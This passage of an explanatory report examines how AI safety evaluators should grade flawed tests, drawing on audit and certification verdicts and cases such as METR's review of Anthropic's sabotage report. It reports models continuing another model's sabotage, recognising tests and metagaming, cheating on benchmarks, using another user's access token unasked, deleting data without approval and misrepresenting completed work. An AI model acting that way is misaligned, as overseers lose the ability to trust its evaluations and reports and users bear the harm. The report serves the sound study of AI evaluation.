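It also added a test in which the model takes over a task that another model has already begun to sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3%, and Opus 4.7 never. The three nonzero rates are informative even if the models recognised the test, but Opus 4.7, like any model with a clean result, may have behaved well because it recognised the test.

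### Apollo Research and GPT-5.6 Sol

In a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo Research found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. In one test, Apollo gave the model an incentive to answer incorrectly, and its accuracy didn't drop.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in another of Apollo's tests for sandbagging, the model was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's attempts to work out what an evaluation is meant to test. A model that adapts to a wrong guess might behave better or worse than it would in real use, so the evaluator knows neither the size nor the direction of the error.

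The evidence on whether Sol was more aware of being tested than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, is mixed. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo found Sol said it was in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI cautioned that this was not necessarily good news. According to Forkast, a trade publication, OpenAI's own measure of metagaming was higher for Sol than for GPT-5.5. The two measures cover different tests, and both count only what the model puts into words.

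Apollo's comparison with other models partly avoids the problem. If awareness improves the behaviour of two models equally, the difference between them may still be informative. But Sol and GPT-5.5 differed on both measures, so an evaluator can't assume that awareness affects them equally. Comparing each model with the last can also miss small increases in risk that add up. If each new model were 10% riskier than the last and no comparison could detect a difference that small, the tenth successor would be 2.6 times as risky as the original.

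In December 2025, Apollo judged that GPT-5.2 was unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming. Two months later, GPT-5.3-Codex scored near-perfectly on Apollo's tests of the ability to sabotage AI research. As models become more capable, evaluators may have to argue that a model wouldn't do something rather than that it couldn't, and evaluation awareness weakens that kind of argument most. Developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic face the same problem. In May 2026, Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had yet observed.

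### More realistic tests

Making tests more realistic can help. When Sonnet 4.5 compared transcripts from UK AISI's improved set-up with those from standard Petri, it judged the UK AISI transcripts less test-like 74% of the time. All the tested models also mentioned tests less often in the improved set-up. An evaluator who has made this kind of comparison can report that the model behaved well on ordinary coding tasks that it could not tell from real use when asked.

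That claim doesn't extend to the sabotage scenarios, which the models could distinguish from real use. It also becomes outdated quickly, because a newer model may detect differences that the last one missed. Evaluators would have to repeat the comparison for each model with new examples of real use, which companies may be reluctant to share.

### Evidence from real use

Evaluators don't have to simulate real use if they observe a model doing real work. Anthropic collected hundreds of reports from staff who used versions of Opus 4.6, and had an older model monitor about 10% of Opus 4.6's actions in internal coding work. Anthropic found no sign of systematic deception, but it did find faults. In one case, Opus 4.6 found another user's access token on an internal system and used it without asking.

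Anthropic also analysed real conversations that outside users had agreed to share, using two methods that gave opposite results. In one analysis, Opus 4.6 misrepresented how much work it had completed more often than Opus 4.5 did. In the other, where both models generated new responses to the same earlier conversations, Opus 4.6 did so less often.

OpenAI uses real conversations to forecast how a new model will behave. It takes past conversations with GPT-5.5, has the new model, Sol, rewrite the final reply, and counts the problems. To check the method, OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the result with GPT-5.5's actual record. For misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so the actual rate behind a forecast of 30 cases per 100,000 might be from 20 to 45, and about half the categories had larger errors.

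Coding agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files and other systems. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools, then showed a judge pairs of real and simulated sessions. Asked to pick the real one, the judge chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with about 50% for a perfect imitation. The simulation predicted that seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without approval, would be more common with Sol than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI's internal monitoring later found an increase of similar size, which is a good reason to take the method seriously.

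With this evidence, an evaluator can say, "In 100,000 real conversations of this kind, we found no cases." At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000, or 3,000 cases in 100 million conversations. That bound assumes that the monitor would have caught every case. The result is also weak evidence about situations that rarely occur in ordinary use, including most of those that UK AISI simulates. Another drawback of a pilot is that people have to use the model before anyone has given a verdict on it.

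### Examining the model's internals

The third remedy is to look for awareness of testing in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, instead of in what it writes. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 pairs of prompts, one indicating a test and the other an ordinary conversation, and recorded the activations for each. The difference between the two sets of activations gave a direction associated with testing. Anthropic then suppressed that direction and reran its behavioural tests. As a control, it also suppressed directions with no relevant meaning.

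In Anthropic's broad automated audit, suppressing one of the four directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly willingness to go along with harmful requests. Anthropic accepts that the model may therefore be more likely to assist misuse in real use than its tests suggest. Alternatively, it says, suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the suspicion would also protect real users. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

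In tests of sabotage, blackmail and framing someone for a crime, misconduct stayed near zero even with the model's awareness of the test suppressed, but the suppression was incomplete. Anthropic examined the blackmail test with an activation oracle, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words. By this measure, the model was very often aware of the test without mentioning it. Suppression nearly eliminated the mentions, while the unspoken awareness fell substantially but remained fairly high. The near-zero rate of blackmail may therefore still come largely from runs in which the model recognised the test.

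The oracle may also overstate how often the model is aware of being tested. Anthropic sampled 50 points in each transcript and counted the model as aware if the oracle's description of any one of them suggested a test. If the oracle wrongly suggested a test at just 2% of points, and these errors were independent, the model would be counted as aware in 64% of transcripts where it was completely unaware (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). To interpret the rates, an evaluator would need to know how often the oracle finds awareness in real conversations.

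After such an experiment, an evaluator can say that the model's behaviour on this test did not change much when they reduced the internal signals associated with testing. That is stronger than a clean result alone, because the evaluator has tried to remove the suspected cause and looked for an effect. It doesn't support the claim that the model was unaware of being tested. For misuse, where behaviour did change, the evaluator should treat the original score as probably too favourable.

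An outside evaluator with only a customer's access can't run these experiments or watch how staff use a model before its release. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that evaluators can't use traditional pre-release testing to establish whether models are merely getting better at avoiding detection, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

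## The verdicts available to an evaluator

An evaluator who knows which flaws are material still has to choose a verdict. AI evaluators have no agreed set of verdicts, but financial auditors do. Auditors' opinions distinguish between finding a problem and being unable to determine whether there is one, which is the distinction AI evaluators most often need.

### The auditor's grid

An auditor who finds nothing materially wrong with a company's accounts gives a clean, or "unmodified", opinion. In other cases, auditors in many countries choose among three other opinions set out in *ISA 705 (Revised)*, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The choice depends on whether the accounts are wrong or the evidence is missing, and on how far the problem extends.

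| Problem | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor couldn't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

If a company overstates the value of its stock in one warehouse, the auditor writes that the accounts are fair "except for the effects of" that error. If a flood has destroyed the warehouse's records, the auditor doesn't know whether there is an error and instead writes "except for the possible effects of". If errors run throughout the accounts, the auditor gives an adverse opinion that the accounts are not fair. If evidence is missing throughout, the auditor disclaims, or declines to give an opinion. The auditor can then write only that the company engaged it to audit the accounts, not that it audited them.

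A problem is pervasive if the auditor can't confine it to specific parts of the accounts, if the affected parts make up a substantial proportion of the whole, or if it concerns disclosures that readers need to understand the accounts. Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, kept this definition in *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026). The standard sets no percentage for "substantial", and CPA Ireland, an accountants' body, says the decision is entirely the auditor's judgement. It also notes that an immaterial problem requires no change to the opinion.

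Evidence may be missing because of an accident, the timing of the work or management's refusal to provide it. It doesn't count as missing if the auditor can get equivalent evidence another way. When management refuses access, the auditor asks it to reconsider, takes the matter to the board and looks for an alternative. If none of this works and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor withdraws or disclaims an opinion. Under ISA 705, a refusal alone doesn't justify concluding that the accounts are wrong. Brundage and colleagues cite ISA 705 as a precedent but go further, because they want AI auditors to draw an "adverse inference" from an unjustified refusal.

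The IAASB's standard for subjects other than historical accounts is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). A related Canadian standard, CSAE 3001, uses the same four types of conclusion for audits of, for example, how well a government programme works. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *7040 Audit Conclusion* (2020) reduces them to "yes", "yes, but" or "no, but", "no", and unable to conclude. One of its examples of "yes, but" is an organisation that has enough capacity for its short-term needs but no long-term plan.

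Most irregularities in an AI evaluation belong in the second row of the grid because they damage the evidence. A crashed server or a broken task doesn't show that a model is dangerous, so an irregularity alone can lead to a qualified or withheld verdict, but not a fail. The exception is an irregularity that is also the behavior being tested, as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating would be in a test of whether it follows the rules.

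### Major and minor nonconformities

Certifiers use a different system when they check an organisation's "management system", the policies, responsibilities and checks through which it runs part of its work. ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for management systems that cover AI. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2015), known as ISO/IEC 17021-1, sets the rules for certifiers of all types of management system.

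A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement. It is major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results and minor if it doesn't, according to definitions reproduced by IAS (2021), an accreditation service. Brand Compliance's *Nonconformities within the management system* gives the absence of any internal audits as an example of a major one. A certifier can also treat a problem as major if it has significant doubt that effective controls are in place. According to ERA's *Major nonconformity*, several minor nonconformities with the same requirement can together count as a major one if they reveal a systemic failure.

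A major nonconformity blocks the certificate because customers would take the certificate to mean that the system works, and the certifier has reason to doubt that. The organisation has to correct the problem, and the certifier has to verify the correction, before the certificate can be issued. For a minor nonconformity, the certifier can issue the certificate once it has accepted a plan to correct the problem.

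Certifiers have some incentive to understate problems, since the organisations they assess pay them. European Accreditation, the association of the bodies that oversee certifiers in Europe, has said that certifiers can't record a nonconformity as an "opportunity for improvement". It also rejected one certifier's definition of "major", which covered only findings with "crucial impact".

A breach is harder to grade when nobody can demonstrate its effect. In a question to European Accreditation, a correspondent argued that such a breach should count as major, as it would have under the 2011 edition of the rules. AI evaluators have the same difficulty with evaluation awareness, because they often can't show that it changed a model's behaviour. Significant doubt should be enough to prevent an unqualified pass on a rule-out claim, because the claim is that the danger is absent.

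An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate concerns how a developer manages its AI work, so it is not a verdict on a model. A developer could earn one and still build a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

### Six verdicts for AI evaluations

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes four verdicts for audits of AI research agents: pass, refuted, inconclusive and not evaluated. An inconclusive verdict comes with a reason, either an incomplete audit or statistical uncertainty. The reason is useful because more runs can reduce statistical uncertainty but can't replace missing access. The protocol also separates a pass from a certificate, which requires an independent authority to review and countersign the result.

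*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) instead uses a single scale from 1 to 4. A rating of 1 means inadequate access, and 2 means adequate access but a failure to meet baseline industry expectations. The system's overall rating can't be higher than its lowest rating for any stage of development or use. Suppose the auditor can't examine the training stage and finds that deployment falls below the baseline. The overall rating is 1, "inadequate access", and a reader who sees only that number won't learn about the failure. Financial auditors avoid this by reporting both, since ISA 705 requires even an auditor who disclaims an opinion to describe any other matters that would have changed the opinion.

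The six verdicts below combine the auditor's grid with the certifier's option of letting an organisation correct a problem. The examples use the invented test from earlier, in which a model makes 200 attempts to build an exploit. The claim being tested is that the model succeeds less than 20% of the time.

| Verdict | Facts that lead to it | Closest equivalent | Example sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
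| Pass | The result meets the criterion and no irregularity affects it | Clean opinion | "The model succeeded in 24 of 200 attempts, with an upper limit of about 16%, and passes." |
| Pass with immaterial irregularities disclosed | The system passes under every plausible treatment of the flaws | Clean opinion; certificate with minor nonconformities | "Four runs were invalid, but the model would pass even if all four had succeeded." |
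| Qualified | A material flaw affects an identified part of the evidence, and the rest still answers a useful question | Qualified opinion | "Except for attacks on mobile phones, where all 20 runs were invalid, the model passes." |
| Conditional | The system passes only under circumstances that someone can maintain and check | No equivalent in the grid; loosely, a certificate with a plan of correction | "The model passes while the developer limits each task to 10 million tokens, the budget tested." |
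| Withheld | A material flaw is pervasive, or the evidence is too thin to support either result | Disclaimer of opinion | "Invalid runs affected every type of target, and the result depends on how they are counted, so there is no verdict." |
| Fail | Reliable evidence contradicts the claim | Adverse opinion; major nonconformity | "The model succeeded in 48 of 200 attempts, or 24%, and fails." |

The evaluator should first check for a fail by resolving every doubt in the system's favour. If the evidence still contradicts the claim, the system fails regardless of any irregularities. Otherwise, the evaluator resolves every doubt against the system. If it still passes, the verdict is a pass, with any irregularities listed. The other three verdicts are for results between these extremes.

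The examples of qualified and withheld verdicts both involve 20 invalid runs. If all 20 were attacks on mobile phones, the evaluator can take phones out of the claim, and the model passes on the other 180 attempts. If the 20 runs were spread across every type of target, the evaluator can't exclude them by narrowing the claim, and the result still depends on how the evaluator counts them.

A qualified verdict is useful only to readers who don't need the part it leaves out. A security team that worries mainly about phones would learn little from the verdict in the example, so for that team it is effectively withheld. In close cases, the choice of verdict also depends on how much harm a mistaken pass would do.

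An auditor wouldn't normally list immaterial errors in the opinion, but an AI evaluator should, because someone may reuse the score for a different claim. For example, four invalid runs that don't matter when the ceiling is 20% would matter if it were 18%.

The auditor's grid has no conditional opinion, probably because accounts describe a period that has already ended. A verdict on an AI system concerns its future use, so a condition can make sense if someone must meet it and someone else can check. A conditional verdict is different from a narrower claim. "The model passes at 10 million tokens" describes what the evaluator tested, while "The model passes while the developer enforces a limit of 10 million tokens" imposes a duty on the developer, and the pass ends if the developer removes the limit.

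An evaluator who withholds a verdict also needs to keep readers from treating it as a pass. ISA 705 bars an auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole from giving a clean opinion on part of them in the same report. Apollo Research's statement on Claude Opus 4.6 served a similar purpose. An evaluator can still give separate verdicts on separate claims, as the Canadian standard allows for separate aspects of a subject, but should specify those claims beforehand. Otherwise the evaluator could pick out whichever part of a failed evaluation went well.

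### How hard the auditor looked

The six verdicts describe what the evaluator found. Readers also need to know how thoroughly the evaluator looked, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of the model and some internal information | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; anything the company hides |
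| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to the model's internals, company records and staff | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and continuous monitoring | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties |
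| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits on fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1 the auditor trusts most of the company's statements, while at AAL-4 the auditor assumes the company may be trying to deceive. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

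An evaluator can reach any verdict, including a fail, with a low level of assurance, since one working exploit refutes the claim that a model can't build any. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could also conclude, with high assurance, that a company's safeguards are very poor.

An AAL-1 pass is not a conditional pass, because the developer has no condition to meet. The developer can't afterwards extend three weeks of testing to several months, and a higher level requires a new audit. Calling the pass "conditional" would also lead readers to expect that someone is enforcing a condition.

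The assurance level restricts which claims an auditor can pass. Querying a model can't show whether the company has a secret training run, so an AAL-1 auditor has to withhold a verdict on that claim. Financial auditors with a high level of assurance state that an organisation has complied with the law, while those with limited assurance state that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that it hasn't. AI evaluators could borrow that wording, and they should print the level next to the verdict.

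### METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report

METR gave something close to a qualified verdict in early 2026. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 considers the risk that the model's actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by corrupting safety research. Anthropic rated this risk "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* agreed with that conclusion but not with all the reasoning behind it.

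METR reviewed a version of the report from 11 February and a revised version from 3 March. It rated each claim separately on how rigorous the analysis was, how adequate the information was and how far METR agreed with the claim. METR called an issue "significant" if the issue added meaningful uncertainty about a claim without affecting the report's key conclusion. It found no "critical" issues, which would have led it to reject that conclusion.

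| Claim | METR in February | METR in March |
|---|---|---|
| The overall risk is very low but not negligible | Agree | Agree |
| 1. Anthropic's current training is unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals | Mostly agree | Agree |
| 2. Anthropic's assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Agree | Agree |
| 3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Uncertain | Uncertain |
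| 4. The model's limited abilities make ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's safeguards | Agree | Agree |

METR had two main reservations. One was that Anthropic relied on artificial scenarios without analysing in depth how often the model recognised them or how this affected its behaviour. The other was that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities. Its main evidence was a survey in which none of 16 staff thought Opus 4.6 could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had at first answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

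Claim 2 is easy to accept because it only reports what Anthropic's assessment found. The weight of that finding depends on Claim 3, since a model that could hide its goals would also produce a clean assessment. METR in effect withheld a verdict on Claim 3. Anthropic writes that none of its first three claims would be enough alone to rule out dangerous goals, so doubt about Claim 3 weakens the case for the overall conclusion.

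A strict auditor might have called the problem pervasive and disclaimed an opinion on the overall risk. METR instead worked out which of Anthropic's arguments the problem affected. Anthropic had described eight ways the model could cause a catastrophe. METR judged that Anthropic's arguments about three of them were weaker because they relied on the alignment assessment, and it fully agreed with the other five. The public had also been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, and METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident without this evidence. An evaluator working before release wouldn't have had it and might have had to withhold the verdict.

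Between the two versions, METR removed two significant issues, six minor ones, and one already resolved in private correspondence. Both significant issues concerned Anthropic's argument. METR had objected that Anthropic traced dangerous goals mainly to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, when they could also arise at other stages. It had also wanted Anthropic to state in testable terms which abilities a model would need for sabotage.

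Anthropic saw METR's draft on 25 February and revised its report within a week, much as companies correct their accounts before the auditor signs. In response, METR raised its rating of Claim 1 but kept its two main reservations, because better wording couldn't make up for the missing experiments. METR published both reviews with a list of the removed issues, so readers can see that the rating rose after Anthropic revised its report.

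### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The verdict can depend on how the evaluator ran the test, even when the test works properly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that a model has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed. Both scores are the best of six, one for each reasoning level. The choice of level matters much more on the Standard harness, where scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, than on the Provider Adapter, where they ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%.

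If the pass criterion were 90%, an evaluator would reject the claim that Astra can solve ARC-AGI-3 using only its own notes, and accept the claim that it can do so using OpenAI's context-management features. Neither verdict would need a qualification, because neither harness is faulty. A verdict that Astra "solves ARC-AGI-3" would be too broad if it didn't mention the harness.

The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it treats every company's model alike. A customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's features has more reason to look at the second result. OpenAI had made a similar case in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With those features on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

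Many readers missed that the scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Astra's score was about 8 times Sol's on that harness, but comparing across harnesses made the ratio look like 13.

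ARC Prize now labels both results on its leaderboard. It also declined to call Astra an artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and goals and don't represent how open-ended the real world is. This second limit on the claim applies to both harnesses.

### Whether AI claims are too vague to audit

Auditors compare accounts with a detailed reporting framework that existed before the audit, but AI evaluators often have no such framework. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing AI systems, found that fewer than 5% of the studies referred to an established standard or certification. Their criteria therefore varied widely, and the review concludes that these audits are closer to evaluations than to formal audits. More than 66% of the studies were concepts or proposals, so the 5% figure describes a young research field better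 than current commercial practice.

Assurance standards don't require a settled framework. The IAASB describes *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* as based on principles and suitable for a broad range of subjects. Its standard for sustainability reports, ISSA 5000, accepts any suitable reporting framework, according to IAASB (2025). According to a guide by Ciferi, suitable criteria under ISAE 3000 must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different people applying them would reach reasonably consistent results. The criteria must also be available to readers.

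This answers the objection in principle, but many AI safety claims would not meet those requirements. "Very low but not negligible" is understandable, yet two competent evaluators could disagree about whether a particular risk is very low. METR similarly noted that Anthropic never specified how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would count as evidence of dangerous goals. Without those criteria, no test result clearly contradicts the claim.

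Anyone can consistently apply a criterion such as "fewer than 20% of 200 attempts succeed", but it may leave out most of what matters about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers and evaluators will usually have to compromise between precision and relevance. If they publish the criterion and their reasons for it, the relying party can judge whether they made the right compromise.

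Pervasiveness is also harder to judge in an AI evaluation than in a financial audit. An auditor can compare a doubtful item with total assets or profit because all of them are measured in money. If 20 of an evaluator's 200 runs are invalid, that is only 10% of the runs, but they may cover nearly all of the danger if they test the most harmful attacks. The evaluator should therefore consider how much the invalid runs matter to the claim as well as what share of the runs they make up.

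## Choosing between certifying and withholding judgment

After a flawed test, an evaluator might certify an unsafe system or refuse to certify a safe one. Whether to certify depends on the flaw, what the evaluator believed before the test, and how much worse one mistake is than the other, as a short calculation shows.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Before testing, the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is unsafe. A sound test passes 90% of safe systems and 5% of unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 such systems, 810 safe ones and 5 unsafe ones would pass, so a system that passes has a 0.6% chance of being unsafe (5 of 815).

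The evaluator then learns that the grader rejected many working exploits, and estimates that the test would pass 40% of unsafe systems. Now 40 unsafe systems pass along with the 810 safe ones, so a passing system has a 4.7% chance of being unsafe (40 of 850).

Let *p* be the chance that certifying would be wrong, and suppose wrongly certifying is *R* times as bad as wrongly withholding. If wrongly withholding counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is *pR* from certifying and 1 − *p* from withholding, so certifying is better when *p* is below 1/(*R* + 1). If *R* is 50, that limit is about 2%, so the evaluator should certify after the sound test but not after the flawed one.

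Attaching conditions to a pass can change the decision. If the developer sells only to vetted customers and monitors their use, an unsafe system might do a fifth of the damage. *R* would then fall to 10 and the limit would rise to about 9%, so a conditional pass can be right at 4.7% even though an unconditional pass is wrong.

Conditions also do harm when a system is safe, because they slow down or turn away legitimate users. In the table, this harm is 0.3, compared with 1 for wrongly withholding judgment.

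| Verdict | Expected cost after the sound test | Expected cost after the flawed test |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pass | 0.31 | 2.35 |
| Conditional pass | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Withheld | 0.99 | 0.95 |

With these costs, a plain pass is best when *p* is below about 0.7%, a conditional pass from there to about 6.5%, and withholding above that.

### Changing the assumptions

The starting estimate matters as much as the flaw.

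| Chance of being unsafe before testing | After passing the sound test | After passing the flawed test |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| 30% | 2.3% | 16% |

If the evaluator estimates the risk at 2% before the test, the system can still pass without qualification despite the flaw. If the initial estimate is 30%, the risk stays above the 2% limit even after the system passes a sound test.

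The cost ratio *R* can also reverse the verdict. A plain pass is right even after the flawed test if *R* is below about 20, and wrong even after the sound test if *R* is above 162.

With the original 10% estimate and an *R* of 50, the evaluator can still give a plain pass as long as the test passes no more than 16% of unsafe systems. If a condition lowers *R* to 10 and has no drawbacks, the limit rises to 81%. A test that passes 81% of unsafe systems and 90% of safe ones barely distinguishes between them, so the verdict would depend almost entirely on the condition. An evaluator who gives a conditional pass after a badly flawed test therefore needs good evidence that the condition works.

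The calculation treats every system as either safe or unsafe, and it assumes that correct verdicts cause no losses, that the developer keeps to the conditions and that withholding prevents a release. Unlike the worst-case bounds for invalid runs, it also needs a starting estimate, and evaluators rarely have firm evidence for one. Evaluators also should not choose *R* alone, since other people bear most of the losses. They can publish a range for *p* and let each relying party apply its own ratio.

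### Repeating the test

The evaluator can also fix the grader and test again. If a system that passed the flawed test also passes a sound one, the chance that it is unsafe falls from 4.7% to about 0.3%. Before the result is known, repeating the test and acting on the result has an expected loss of about 0.21, plus the loss from the extra work and delay. A conditional pass has an expected loss of 0.76, so repeating the test is better if the work and delay add less than about 0.55, or a little over half the loss from wrongly withholding.

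Counting a second pass as further evidence of safety assumes that the second test's errors are unrelated to the first's. If an unsafe system passed because it recognised the test, it will probably recognise the repeat too, and a second pass adds almost no evidence. It also assumes that the evaluator doesn't keep repeating the test until the system passes.

### The strict and lenient positions

On the strict view, any serious irregularity voids the result, because evaluators will test less carefully if they can get the same verdict by explaining their errors afterwards. Suppose one test in ten has the grader fault from the example and nobody notices. On average, a passing system then has a 1.0% chance of being unsafe. If tolerance makes evaluators careless and half of all tests have the fault, the chance rises to 2.7%, above the limit. Everyone who relies on a pass bears that risk, including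 people who rely on the careful evaluators.

The best objection to the strict rule is that it penalizes evaluators for looking for irregularities. An evaluator who reads every transcript will find more of them than one who reads none, and would have more results voided. A developer that dislikes a failing result could also search for an irregularity to void it.

The lenient view is that harmless errors shouldn't void good evidence. Anthropic corrected one such error in its results for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. A better cheating detector flagged 11 answers that the model had reached by unintended routes. When Anthropic blocked the leaked solutions and reran those 11 problems, the model still solved 8. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, too small a change to justify voiding the whole result.

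Whoever decides which errors are harmless usually wants to finish the job. In the worked example, suppose the evaluator isn't sure whether the grader fault let more unsafe systems through. If they put the chance at 30%, *p* is 1.9% and the system passes, but at 35%, *p* is 2.1% and it doesn't. Nobody can estimate such a chance that precisely, so an evaluator could reach either verdict without being obviously wrong.

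The same flaw can also be harmless for one claim and serious for another. In an Anthropic trial, experts used Opus 4.6 to write a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus. They made an average of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18, compared with 5.6 for experts using the older Opus 4.5. But the Opus 4.6 group had three days and the Opus 4.5 group had four. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 errors as an important warning, but it had since lowered the limit to 1.8.

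The lenient view is right about the claim that Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold. Neither irregularity weakens that claim much, because 6.6 is well above both limits. When Anthropic explained its decision, it also mentioned that Opus 4.6 was less helpful than its predecessor. The difference in time undermines that claim, so the strict view is right about it.

Evaluators could combine the two by presuming that a serious irregularity matters until someone repeats the affected runs or shows that the margin is too large for the irregularity to have changed the outcome. They would keep the evidence that is still sound, but if they had been careless, they would have to spend time on the repair.

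### Why withholding is not neutral

An evaluator who withholds a verdict leaves the release decision to someone else, who may have less information. Outside evaluators of frontier AI usually can't stop a release, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 without a formal assessment from Apollo Research. Customers who hear no objection may assume the evaluator had none.

In the worked example, withholding judgment has an expected loss of 0.95 only if it keeps the system off the market. If the developer releases the system anyway, without conditions, the expected loss is 2.35, the same as for a plain pass.

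The chance that a developer will ignore a withheld verdict can make a conditional pass look better than it should. When *p* is 8%, withholding has the lowest expected loss if the developer respects it, but a conditional pass has a lower expected loss if there is more than about a 5% chance that the developer won't. A developer could exploit this by threatening to release regardless. A developer willing to ignore a withheld verdict may also ignore the conditions, in which case the evaluator has endorsed the release and gained nothing.

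### Treating "cannot rule out" as "threshold crossed"

Developers can avoid part of this problem by deciding beforehand what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, requires stronger protections if a model reaches a capability threshold. According to Anthropic, it also requires them if the company hasn't yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold.

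| Model | Threshold in doubt | Evidence when the developer applied the default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for help with weapons of mass destruction | Clearly better results than its predecessor on key tests |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | "High" in biology | Small gains over models already close to the threshold |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | "High" in cybersecurity | Passed all three warning tests |
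| GPT-6 Astra (August 2026) | "Critical" in cybersecurity | Early test results and expert assessments |

Anthropic had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, but couldn't rule it out. It added classifiers that block a narrow class of weapons-related answers, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. It kept the right to remove the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. The classifiers added moderate computing costs and could occasionally block legitimate questions. These protections correspond to the condition in the worked example, and their small burden makes a precautionary default easy to justify.

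OpenAI used similar reasoning for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it argued that several small improvements could together put a model over the threshold. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been deeply irresponsible to release the agent without comprehensive safeguards.

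The default also made one irregularity much less important. The agent's behaviour apparently changed during SecureBio's testing, and it began answering after a single reasoning step of about 15 seconds. Its scores on some biology questions fell below those of o3, an older model. This irregularity would have weakened a claim that the agent was below the threshold, but OpenAI wasn't making that claim.

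OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which covers a coding model, explains that passing all three cybersecurity tests is necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, because the tests lack features of real attacks such as active defences. Because of technical problems, OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in one of these tests, CVE-Bench, which covers attacks on web applications. The model scored 90%, so its score on the full set could have been anywhere from about 77% to 92%. If the missing challenges were unusually hard, OpenAI may have rated the model too high, which would lead to some unnecessary safeguards. OpenAI also counts refusals as successes when it judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that a model doesn't look harmless just because it declined to answer.

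Withholding judgment was more disruptive in Astra's case. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all agentic use of the model for risky actions.

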